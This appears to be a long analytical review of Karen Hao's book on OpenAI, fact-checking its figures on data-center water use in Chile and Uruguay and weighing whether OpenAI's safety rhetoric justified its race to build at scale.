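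Salty water corrodes machinery, so many companies take drinking water from the public supply, though Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated wastewater, according to a WIRED article on the dispute over Hao's figures. Air cooling avoids evaporation, but its chillers and fans need more electricity, as Andrés Díaz, a Chilean engineer who specializes in cooling electronics, explains in GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, a report from the newspaper El Mercurio. A community that persuades a company to save water may therefore be moving part of the burden to the power grid.

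Many power stations use water too, but return most of it to the river or lake it came from. Water withdrawal is everything taken from a source, and consumption is the part that does not go back. Hao confused the two in another passage, which she later corrected.

### Google's project in Cerrillos

In 2019 Google applied, through a subsidiary called Dataluna, to build a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a municipality of roughly 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago. Chile was nine years into a severe drought. MOSACAT, a local group that campaigns over water and land, read all 347 pages of the application and found that the site might take 169 liters of water a second.

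Residents had little chance to object. According to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), Santiago's environmental court, the regulator began its review on 19 July 2019, received a request for public consultation on 19 August, and rejected the request as too late.

On 31 January 2020, Chile's water authority wrote that it could not dismiss a predicted 60-centimeter drop in well levels as insignificant, and that Google should propose ways to reduce its pumping. The environmental regulator asked for clarification. A week after its first letter, the water authority replied that the project would apparently have no effect. The regulator approved the data center on 24 February.

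The water authority changed its mind because Google had acquired existing water rights and moved them to Cerrillos. Fee records showed no sign that the earlier owners had left those rights unused. If they had been pumping the same amount from the same aquifer, the data center would have replaced their use without adding to the total withdrawn. This is the best argument for the original project, and critics rarely mention it. But the authority admitted that it lacked the field data to confirm the theory and that Google's information was deficient. It had also closed the aquifer to new rights in November 2019 because existing claims exceeded what the aquifer could supply.

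After Google proposed to switch to air cooling in February 2022, the municipality and 13 of the 14 residents who had gone to court dropped their claims. Only Claudia Fuentes Lizama continued, and she won a partial victory in February 2024. The court ordered the regulator to reassess the project's effect on water, taking climate change into account, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission*. CBS News' *Google halts plan for $200 million data center in Chile* reports that Google halted the plan that September and promised that a new process would "start from scratch". Hao's book came out eight months after Google abandoned the proposal to take 169 liters a second.

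In June 2026, Google returned with a new design for a data center on the same land in Cerrillos, again costing $200 million. It uses 63 air-cooled units and no cooling water. It also includes 44 diesel generators for power cuts and storage for about 696 tonnes of fuel. Under the old rules, storing more than 80 tonnes required an environmental review, but a decree published in January 2026 raised the limit to 1,000. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that the regulator decided on 16 October that the project needed no review.

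MOSACAT and other groups had already asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They argue that the government tailored the decree to data centers, because it raised the limits for storing fuel but not for producing it (Roa Núñez, 2026, *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*). Officials may simply have thought that generators that rarely run don't justify a long review. Still, the residents who forced Google to change its plans now have no formal role in reviewing the new ones.

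Their complaints have changed with the design. In November 2026 MOSACAT raised noise, heat and electricity use, as well as water, with a committee of the regional council and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The objection about water is now much weaker, but a review could have tested the others.

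### The thousandfold error

In the book, Hao wrote that the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents of Cerrillos. She began with the flow in Google's application:

169 liters × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 5,329,584,000 liters a year

She then divided by the residents' use in 2019, which a Chilean journalist working with her had from a freedom of information request to the municipal water utility:

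5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 = 1,045

The utility had labeled its figures as liters, but they were in cubic meters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters. The residents had used about 5.1 billion liters, so the correct ratio is 1.045. At the full permitted flow, the data center would have used about 5 percent more water than the people of Cerrillos.

Dividing the utility's number by the population would have exposed the problem:

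5,097,946 liters ÷ 88,000 people ÷ 365 days = 0.16 liters per person per day

That is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet. With the right unit, the figure is 159 liters, which is ordinary for a city. The total in the document, 5,097,946.72, was another sign that the unit was not liters, because no utility measures a town's water to the hundredth of a liter.

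Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, found the error six months after publication. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) pointed out that Hao had said one building used as much water as a city of 88 million. Hao replied in the comments that the figure had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, she had asked her Chilean collaborator to check whether the utility had mixed up liters and cubic meters. The utility never answered, so they consulted Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute, and they confirmed the number.

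Hao had suspected the right mistake but trusted other people's word instead of doing a calculation that takes a minute. Her fact-checkers and reviewers also missed it, and she repeated the claim in interviews. AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centers* (October 2024) had already made a far better comparison, putting the planned consumption at about the same level as that of the suburb's inhabitants, though its figure in liters was too high.

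Hao (2025) published the correction on 17 December, a month after Masley's challenge, and took full responsibility. She now writes that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley praised her for being direct and for fixing both major errors he had found.

### What the site would probably have used

The corrected sentence is still based on the data center pumping at its limit all year. Masley objected that companies ask for enough water to cover the hottest days with every machine running, and normally use much less. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission for a similar amount and used about 20 percent of it. Using them as a guide, he estimated that the Cerrillos data center would need around a million gallons, or 3.8 million liters, a day. He concluded that it would have raised demand by 3 percent on the public water system,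 which serves about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and its neighbors.

He miscalculates the annual total as 1.77 billion liters. At 3.8 million liters a day, the total is 1.39 billion, or 2.6 percent of the system's annual supply of 54.1 billion liters. His mistake slightly weakened his case by overstating the water use.

Google's older data center in Quilicura, on the other side of Santiago, is a closer comparison than Oregon. Google has rights to 50 liters a second there, or about 1.58 billion liters a year. GDA quotes a Google manager as saying the site used about 461 million liters in 2024, or 29 percent of that allowance. AFP had earlier reported about a billion liters, or 63 percent, so the share Google uses is uncertain.

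| Assumption about Cerrillos | Liters a year | Compared with residents' use | Share of the wider public supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full permitted flow | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
| Same rate as Quilicura, using Google's figure | 1.56 billion | 31% | 2.9% |
| Masley's estimate, with the sum corrected | 1.39 billion | 27% | 2.6% |

The permitted maximum also seems high for the amount of heat the site would need to remove. The generators in the new design have a combined capacity of about 120 megawatts and are meant to carry the site through a power cut. Removing 120 megawatts of heat by evaporation takes about 50 liters of water a second, or perhaps 70 including the water drained from the towers. If the first design was of similar size, it could hardly have used 169 liters a second.

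Hao wrote that she kept the maximum because no discount has strong scientific support, so choosing one would be speculation, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon did so in the Spanish region of Aragon, where it sought a 48 percent increase for three existing data centers. That example is a fair reply to Masley's claim that actual use is "always" well below the permit. But a range would be more informative than the maximum alone. Hao could have said that the site might use between a quarter of the residents' consumption and all of it.

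Masley's claim that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500 combines her clear thousandfold mistake with his own judgment about how much of the permit Google would use. Each writer's comparison also helps their own argument. Five billion liters looks enormous next to the water used by households in one small municipality, and moderate next to the water used by a system that serves 650,000 people.

Both comparisons also treat Google's water as coming from the public supply. Hao wrote in the book that Google would take water directly from it, and Masley counted Google's use as extra demand on it. According to the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, however, Google would have pumped untreated groundwater from three wells of its own. This would have affected the neighbors' tap water only through the aquifer. *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026) reports that the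 aquifer provides water to a large part of Santiago's population. The 60-centimeter fall in well levels is therefore a better measure of possible harm than either percentage. It received much less attention, probably because a comparison with household use is easier to picture.

A more modest version of Hao's claim still holds. Google sought the right to take as much water as a municipality's households use, from an aquifer already closed to new claims, during a historic drought. The court found the official assessment inadequate, and the residents' campaign got the water-cooled design withdrawn. WIRED reached a similar view, calling a request on this scale "nothing to sneeze at". But the idea that one building consumes a thousand times as much water as a town is wrong, and it did much to make the project look like colonial plunder.

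### The projection for 2027

Hao's second correction concerned AI's global water use. The book had said that by 2027 AI could consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. She took this from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside and elsewhere. Masley noticed that the paper gives that range for water withdrawal, and gives a much lower range for consumption in the next sentence.

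| Projection for global AI in 2027 | Billion cubic meters | Billion US gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Water withdrawal | 4.2 to 6.6 | 1,100 to 1,700 |
| Water consumption | 0.38 to 0.60 | 100 to 158 |

Most of the difference comes from power stations, which withdraw a lot of water and return nearly all of it. Hao also introduced the figure with a remark about data centers using "potable—yes, potable—water", but Masley calculated that only about 3 percent of her total was drinking water for use in data centers.

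The revised passage describes the water as "predominantly fresh", says that AI could "use" it, and compares it with the amount withdrawn in the UK. It also explains that the total includes water for generating electricity. The wording is accurate, although many readers will still take "use" to mean that the water is gone. Giving both ranges would have been clearer.

Researchers disagree over whether to count the water used by the power stations that supply data centers. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computers' energy use for decades and helped write a recent Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory paper on the subject, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks they should not, because we seldom do so for other industries. That is a good reason not to compare AI's full footprint, including power stations, with only the water from a golf course's sprinklers. But if a utility builds a new power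 station because of a data center, people who live near the station's water source have an interest in knowing how much water it uses.

AI's water consumption may not stay low for long. It could already have reached in 2025 the level that the Riverside paper projected for 2027, which was 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters. In December 2025, the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated AI's water footprint for that year at about 0.31 to 0.77 billion cubic meters. The two estimates used different methods, and de Vries-Gao's range is wide because companies disclose so little. Even the Riverside paper's high figure for withdrawals, 6.6 billion cubic meters, is under 0.2 percent of the roughly 4,000 billion that people withdraw worldwide each year.

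### Uruguay

Hao's other South American example also involves Google, which announced a data center near Montevideo in 2019. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, asked the environment ministry how much water it would use, but the ministry refused, calling the figures proprietary. He sued, won in March 2023, and learned that the data center would take two million gallons (about 7.6 million liters) a day from the drinking-water supply. Hao's book equates this with the daily use of 55,000 people, a plausible 138 liters each.

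That year a record drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water, and thousands of people protested. Google later switched the planned facility to air cooling, which AFP described as more expensive. According to Hao, the company also cut the facility to a third of its planned size.

Masley estimated the likely use at 0.3 percent of the city's supply, again assuming that Google would take a fifth of its maximum, which would have been about 1.5 percent. He also criticized Hao for suggesting it was sinister that more than 80 percent of Uruguay's fresh water goes to industry, mostly farming. He was right about that, since farms and factories take most of the water in most countries.

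The data center had not yet been built, so it did not cause the shortage, and cancelling it would not have ended the shortage. Hao's argument about secrecy is stronger. A citizen had to go to court to learn how much public drinking water his government planned to supply to a foreign company. Such secrecy occurs in rich countries too. WIRED reports that a city in Oregon spent months in 2022 in a legal fight with the state's main newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. Google began publishing figures for its sites afterwards.

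### Large totals and local strain

Electricity is the larger worry worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reported strong growth the following year despite tightening bottlenecks. Storrow's *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (2026) reported a 17 percent rise, which would bring the total to about 485 terawatt-hours. Data centers also handle email, video and bank payments, so AI accounts for only part of this use.

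Data centers use one or two percent of the world's electricity, but their share can be much larger locally. In Ireland, they used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers, about a hundred times as many as Chile. They used 4.4 percent of U.S. electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The effect of a data center's water use depends on its location, because saving water in rainy Ireland does not help Santiago. Carbon emissions matter as a global total, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it comes from. The Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, which is small for so large a country. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water was not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but that AI data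 centers would be "a big problem" in places already short of it.

That warning does not always hold in dry places. Hao writes at length about drought in Arizona but never gives the data centers' share of the state's water. Masley quotes an estimate of 905 million gallons in 2025 for data centers in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. That is 0.12 percent of the county's water use, while golf courses take nearly 4 percent. He adds that data centers there bring in about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf does. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI is draining Phoenix. They are of little use for judging the effect on a particular town with a single well field, and the county's data centers will use more water as companies finish the sites they are building.

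Most people who pay for data centers' growing use of electricity will do so through their own bills. On the grid run by PJM, the largest American grid operator, power companies pay generators in advance to be available when demand is highest, and they pass the cost on to customers, including households in Ohio and New Jersey. These payments cost $14.7 billion for the year from June 2025, and PJM's independent market monitor calculated that $9.3 billion of that was due to existing data centers and expected ones not yet built.

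Demand from data centers does not always raise prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. This works while the grid has spare capacity, but when utilities have to build new power stations and lines, the effect on prices depends on whether regulators make the data center pay for them.

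### OpenAI's own share

The race for size that Hao blames on OpenAI can't explain the two South American projects, because Google had planned both by 2019, before that race began. It could help explain why Google returned to Cerrillos in 2026.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa in 2022, in data centers owned by Microsoft, while the state was in its second year of drought. In one month of the training, those data centers consumed 11.5 million gallons of water, or 6 percent of the local water district's total, according to an Associated Press report that Hao cites. Masley answers that 14 acres of Iowa corn need as much, and that an average corn farm has 346 acres. Both figures are right. The amount would hardly matter to the state as a whole, but it matters to a utility that has to find another 6 percent in a dry summer, because rain that fell on cornfields can't supply its customers.

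OpenAI prefers to discuss its water and power use per query. In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. WIRED pointed out that he did not define an average query or say whether the figures included training. The electricity figure is believable for a short text exchange. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt to its own chatbot that August and published its method.

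Users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer, so Altman's numbers can be turned into totals:

2.5 billion × 0.34 watt-hours = 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 35 megawatts running constantly

Altman's per-query figures imply that ChatGPT's users consume roughly 800,000 liters of water a day with their questions, about a twentieth of the permitted flow at Cerrillos. Asking for a recipe therefore uses too little to feel guilty about. But OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, is designed for about 1,200 megawatts, about 34 times the power that Altman's figure implies for all those questions. The rest is for training, for video and long automated tasks that take far more computing than a short answer, and for growth that OpenAI expects. Even if each task keeps needing less power, the per-query figure is a poor guide to the scale of what the company is building.

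At full load, Abilene would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as a million American homes. Its cooling water circulates in a closed loop, so little of it evaporates. The developer has also added a gas-fired power plant of about 360 megawatts. As in Cerrillos, using less local water requires more electricity, and here people nearby are also exposed to exhaust from the gas turbines. OpenAI has plans in poorer countries too, including a letter of intent, signed in October 2025, for a data center of up to 500 megawatts in Argentina.

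The nearest American parallel to the Cerrillos dispute is in Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community near Ann Arbor. In September 2025 the township board voted against rezoning farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks, accepting the project in return for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes. In late October, OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site would be part of Stargate and would draw more than a gigawatt. The local utility asked state regulators to approve its contracts to supply the data center without a full hearing. Michigan's attorney general wanted a hearing, where outside parties could have questioned the utility's claim that other customers would not pay for the data center. In December the regulators approved the contracts without one, but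 attached conditions meant to protect those customers.

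## Did OpenAI use talk of safety to justify building at scale?

OpenAI's leaders have often defended their spending on chips and data centers with an argument about safety. As Hao reconstructs it, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. AGI is coming, and nobody can stop it.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape what happens to everyone else.
3. Careful people should therefore build it first.
4. Scaling is the fastest way to get there.
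5. So the careful people must raise vast sums of money and keep their methods from less careful rivals.

A person could accept this argument without being greedy. But someone who only wanted to run the world's largest AI company would do the same things, so the spending alone can't confirm or refute Hao's accusation.

The third step is the weakest, because the people at every laboratory can decide that they are the careful ones. DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI's founders still set out to beat them. A new competitor can also make the race itself more dangerous. Suppose that AI from a careless laboratory has a probability *d* of causing a catastrophe, and AI from a careful one has a lower probability *c*. A careful laboratory enters the race with a chance *q* of finishing first, but the added competition raises the risk by *s* whoever wins. The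 total risk is then:

*d* − *q*(*d* − *c*) + *s*

Entering the race helps only if *q*(*d* − *c*) is greater than *s*. If *d* is 20 percent, *c* is 10 percent and *q* is 30 percent, the careful laboratory's entry removes 3 percentage points of risk, and it does more harm than good if the added competition raises the risk by more than that. Nobody knows the real numbers. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that adding teams can increase the danger, since each team has more reason to skimp on precautions.

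### The founding emails

Altman made the core of this argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, in which he proposed the laboratory. The email appears in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it couldn't, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run through some kind of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world.

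A month later Altman added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious, which supports Hao's complaint that a tiny group wanted to control AI on everyone's behalf. But two of his other proposals make it harder to call the mission a front, because someone who only wanted to dominate a market would have had little reason to make them. He wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest. In November he planned a bylaw that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

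Private emails are better evidence of belief than press releases, but Altman was writing to a man whose money he wanted, and Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014. Altman had, however, expressed similar fears on his blog in February 2015. Musk expressed both fear and rivalry in his messages. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

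The founders also used the mission to hire people. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff, he told Musk they were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He also asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A few weeks later, Sutskever wrote that sharing all research was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

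Scaling came into the argument later. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field still lacked key ideas, that top people produced those ideas, and that massive computing clusters played "a less important role". So the founders wanted to be first before they believed it would take enormous computers. By the end of 2018 Musk was telling them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," in an email that OpenAI later published and Fortune (2024) quoted. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

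Hao told Big Think that she used to think OpenAI began with good intentions and went astray, but now believes Musk and Altman had an "egotistical motive" from the start, because they wanted to dominate AI in Google's place. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's plan to restructure, uses Altman's first email to argue nearly the opposite, that OpenAI was an attempt to solve the problem of companies developing AGI for profit. The email contains both ideas, and Altman could have held both.

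Sutskever, one of Altman's co-founders, was unsure. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a planned for-profit company, he wrote to Musk and Altman. According to the trial exhibits on Tech Emails, he shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create "an AGI dictatorship". In the part addressed to Altman, which Hao quotes in her book, he asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Sutskever had worked with Altman for nearly two years and had far better access to him than any journalist.

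### AGI as a belief

Hao thinks AGI works more like a religious idea than a scientific one. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), she described "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley and said AGI was not "scientifically grounded". Part of her evidence is that people she had followed for years changed their beliefs dramatically after they joined OpenAI, where everyone they spoke to each day believed the same thing.

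She also argues that the company changes its description of AGI to suit the listener. *AI公司需向善* (裴, 2026), a China Youth Daily profile of Hao, gives her examples. OpenAI describes AGI to consumers as a super digital assistant, and to Congress as a system that will cure cancer, solve climate change and end poverty. With Microsoft, it defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in revenue. The Information, which reported on that agreement in December 2024, said the figure was for profits.

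The first two descriptions are less damning than Hao suggests. A system that outperformed people at most valuable work could presumably be a good assistant and also speed up cancer research, so OpenAI may be describing the benefit that each audience cares about. In a related criticism, *Book Review*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, accuses Hao of dismissing AGI because nobody can define "intelligence", although most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, concern what a system can do.

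The agreement with Microsoft is a better example, because the definition of AGI determined who owned what. Under what Altman called the "sufficient AGI clause", OpenAI would stop sharing its technology with Microsoft once it reached AGI. The clause was a safeguard against one company profiting from a technology meant for everyone. But Hao reports that Altman told employees in 2024 that "we all think differently now" and that AGI would arrive gradually, with no clean cutoff. He may have been right about the technology, but the clause is of little use if there is no particular moment when AGI arrives. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

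In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao writes that the AI industry's two camps were "preaching from the same bible". "Doomers" fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "Boomers" think it will bring abundance and want to build it as fast as possible. Yet each camp treated AGI as nearly inevitable and claimed the moral authority to keep it under its own control.

According to the chapter, fear of AI also brought people and money into the field. Funding for AI safety research associated with effective altruism rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that in the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged believers to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to watch over the companies. The funding was small compared with the billion dollars Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, so it can't explain much of the race, and the skilled people the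 movement supplied probably mattered more.

Hao's best evidence is the work those people produced. She lists scaling laws, code generation and training on human rankings of answers among the projects that began as safety work at OpenAI and later made the company successful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the ranking method in 2017 partly because engineers can't write down everything they want a program to do, and a program that pursues a badly specified goal could be dangerous. The same method made language models polite and useful enough to sell, so a researcher who sincerely worked on safety could also improve the company's products without doing anything differently.

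### The charter, GPT-3 and the Anthropic split

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the formula above, this promise would lower *s*, because two careful laboratories would no longer push each other to hurry.

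OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are, and no outsider can invoke its promise to help one. In the same document, the company said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It could act on that aim immediately, but it has to help a rival only if it agrees that a safety-conscious one is ahead.

The trigger may be near, by Altman's own forecast. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic, a competitor founded by OpenAI's former safety staff, would be an obvious candidate for assistance. The two companies came closest to combining in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined.

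In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for the company in April 2026 without repeating the clause. He mentioned only periods when OpenAI might need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, emphasized the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. This removal means less than it seems to, because the mission sentence in the 2018 charter doesn't contain the word either. The missing clause matters more because it would have required OpenAI to do something expensive.

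The split that produced Anthropic began with disagreements over Microsoft and GPT-3. Hao writes that after Microsoft's 2019 investment, safety researchers were stunned to learn how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised the company, because the terms did not match what he had told them. Some of these researchers were also building GPT-3, the most powerful model of the time. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, the first and last names on the paper that introduced it, left to found Anthropic.

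Hao told Big Think that in 2019 the Doomers wanted to advance the technology quickly but not release it, so they would have time to make it safe before anyone else caught up. The plan depended on secrecy and control over releases, but the Doomers had neither. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. By Hao's account, Altman had already made each decision about the Microsoft deal and the release, while letting the dissenters believe they had a real say.

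Amodei and his sister Daniela, who had been in charge of safety and policy, left at the end of that year. They later described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Fortune (2025), citing Hao's book. After leaving, they founded a company that also trains very large models and became one of OpenAI's main rivals. This repeats the race argument, with OpenAI in the place Google had in 2015. It is stronger support for Hao's claim that fear fed the race than anything Altman has said, and it requires no evidence that the Amodeis were insincere.

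### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work.

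OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had spread the promised amount evenly, the team would have received 5 percent of that base each year. Once OpenAI's capacity had tripled, this would have been less than 2 percent of its computing power.

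The promise ran for four years, so a low figure after ten months does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke it. The company's other decisions are harder to defend. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. The team had published one notable paper, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had prevented more ambitious work.

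Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis. One said it had existed from the start, which would make it hard to blame on Sutskever's loss of influence. Leike posted that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By Hao's account, Altman had told staff two days earlier that, as far as he understood, Leike had no worries about the level of computing power. Altman and Brockman replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and would emphasize testing models in development over theories about future ones. That is a respectable scientific position, but OpenAI had announced the opposite priority less than a year earlier.

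More departures followed. By late August 2024, Fortune could name eight other researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder.

### Safety and the board crisis

Transformer concludes from the books by Hao and Hagey that the move to dismiss Altman in November 2023 began with two senior executives, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Both complained mainly about Altman's dishonesty and the chaos he caused. The books support a less dramatic account than the common one of a fight between Doomers and Boomers.

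Some of Altman's alleged dishonesty concerned safety checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before release. Hao writes that Altman praised this process to the directors at a meeting, and that an employee then told one of them about a violation Altman had not mentioned, in which Microsoft gave some users in India access to GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. In 2023 Altman told Murati that the legal team had cleared a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the review. Jason Kwon, who oversaw that team, had no idea how Altman had got that impression.

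Neither incident endangered humanity, and an early test of GPT-4 in India probably harmed nobody. They matter because the procedure was meant for models that might one day be dangerous, and a company that skips it for harmless ones loses the habit of following it. Murati said she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to Hao's reporting, quoted in Fortune. She and Sutskever objected to Altman leading the work, but they accepted that AGI was coming and that someone at OpenAI would lead the world to it.

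### What safety researchers say in reply

Many people who fear AI catastrophe have opposed the race from the beginning. Six days after OpenAI was announced in December 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay, "Should AI Be Open?", arguing that OpenAI's plan to share everything could make a disaster more likely. Someone sent the essay to Musk, and it prompted Sutskever's email about sharing less in future. In March 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign away his right to criticize OpenAI, quit because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

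Hao's claim that both camps share a bible is weak evidence that one serves the other. Arms-control campaigners and bomb designers agree that nuclear weapons are extraordinarily powerful, but that doesn't mean the campaigners work for the designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that all work toward superhuman AI should stop worldwide. Hao told Big Think that the book was "squarely doomer rhetoric" without scientific evidence, and that such talk helps OpenAI by justifying tight control over the technology. But a worldwide ban would end OpenAI's main project, so the book can help the company only if readers believe its description of AI's power and ignore its recommendation. Some investors may well do this, though it seems unfair to hold Yudkowsky and Soares responsible.

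People can exploit a belief that others sincerely hold. Hao herself reports in *Gods and Demons* that many Doomers felt Altman was twisting their work into something opposed to their values. On that account, they look more like the people whose labor OpenAI used than like partners in a deception.

Whether AI is dangerous is also a separate question from who profits by saying so. Transformer praises Hao's reporting as exemplary but objects that she dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on our doorstep". It ends by regretting that Altman is still in charge of developing AGI. Another reader with similar worries compiled quotations from the book to show that Altman was manipulative and had a frightening amount of power, but apologized for the irony of focusing on him when Hao's larger theme is that the industry ignores people without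 power. Such readers use Hao's evidence to argue that AI needs more trustworthy leaders. Hao rejects that conclusion because she doesn't think any small group should control AI.

She replies that good intentions have often failed to produce good results. She told Big Think that some people in the movement now admit they sped the technology up while trying to slow it down. This is a fair criticism of those who joined OpenAI or founded Anthropic, but it hardly applies to those who spent the same years asking everyone to stop building the technology.

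### Cynicism, sincere belief or self-deception

Hao makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of safety helped OpenAI raise money, hire people and deflect criticism. The emails about recruitment and the history of GPT-3 support this, regardless of what anyone believed. The second is that the mission was a front. This claim depends on what particular people thought, and there are at least three competing explanations.

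| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cynical use: the leaders did not believe in the danger | Altman told opposing groups what each wanted to hear; the superalignment team lacked chips | The founders discussed the danger in private and planned rules to limit themselves |
| Sincere belief: they feared AI and acted on the fear | Staff resigned and gave up money; OpenAI halted training in 2026 | Safety work often lost when it competed with products |
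| Self-deception: they believed in the danger but settled each doubt in favor of growth | The reasons for building changed while the building continued | The 2026 halt was expensive and slowed the company down |

The evidence for cynicism is mostly about Altman. Hao writes that before OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, Altman privately agreed with the safety staff that the company was not investing enough in their research, but privately pressed the product staff to keep going. In 2024, when safety researchers questioned his plan for a chip company, he asked how long they would delay "a cure for cancer" to avoid risks. Then he seemed to remember his audience and said that for a risk of extinction, the delay should perhaps be infinitely long. Altman could have said these things out of cynicism, or because he dislikes conflict and half believes both sides.

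Hao thinks that some people sincerely believed the talk of doom and utopia. She told Big Think that she first took it for rhetoric, until she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing everyone they loved. She compares them to characters in the novel *Dune*, in which people who spread a myth come to believe it. This explanation, that they deceived themselves, fits poorly with her statement that the founders wanted to dominate from the start.

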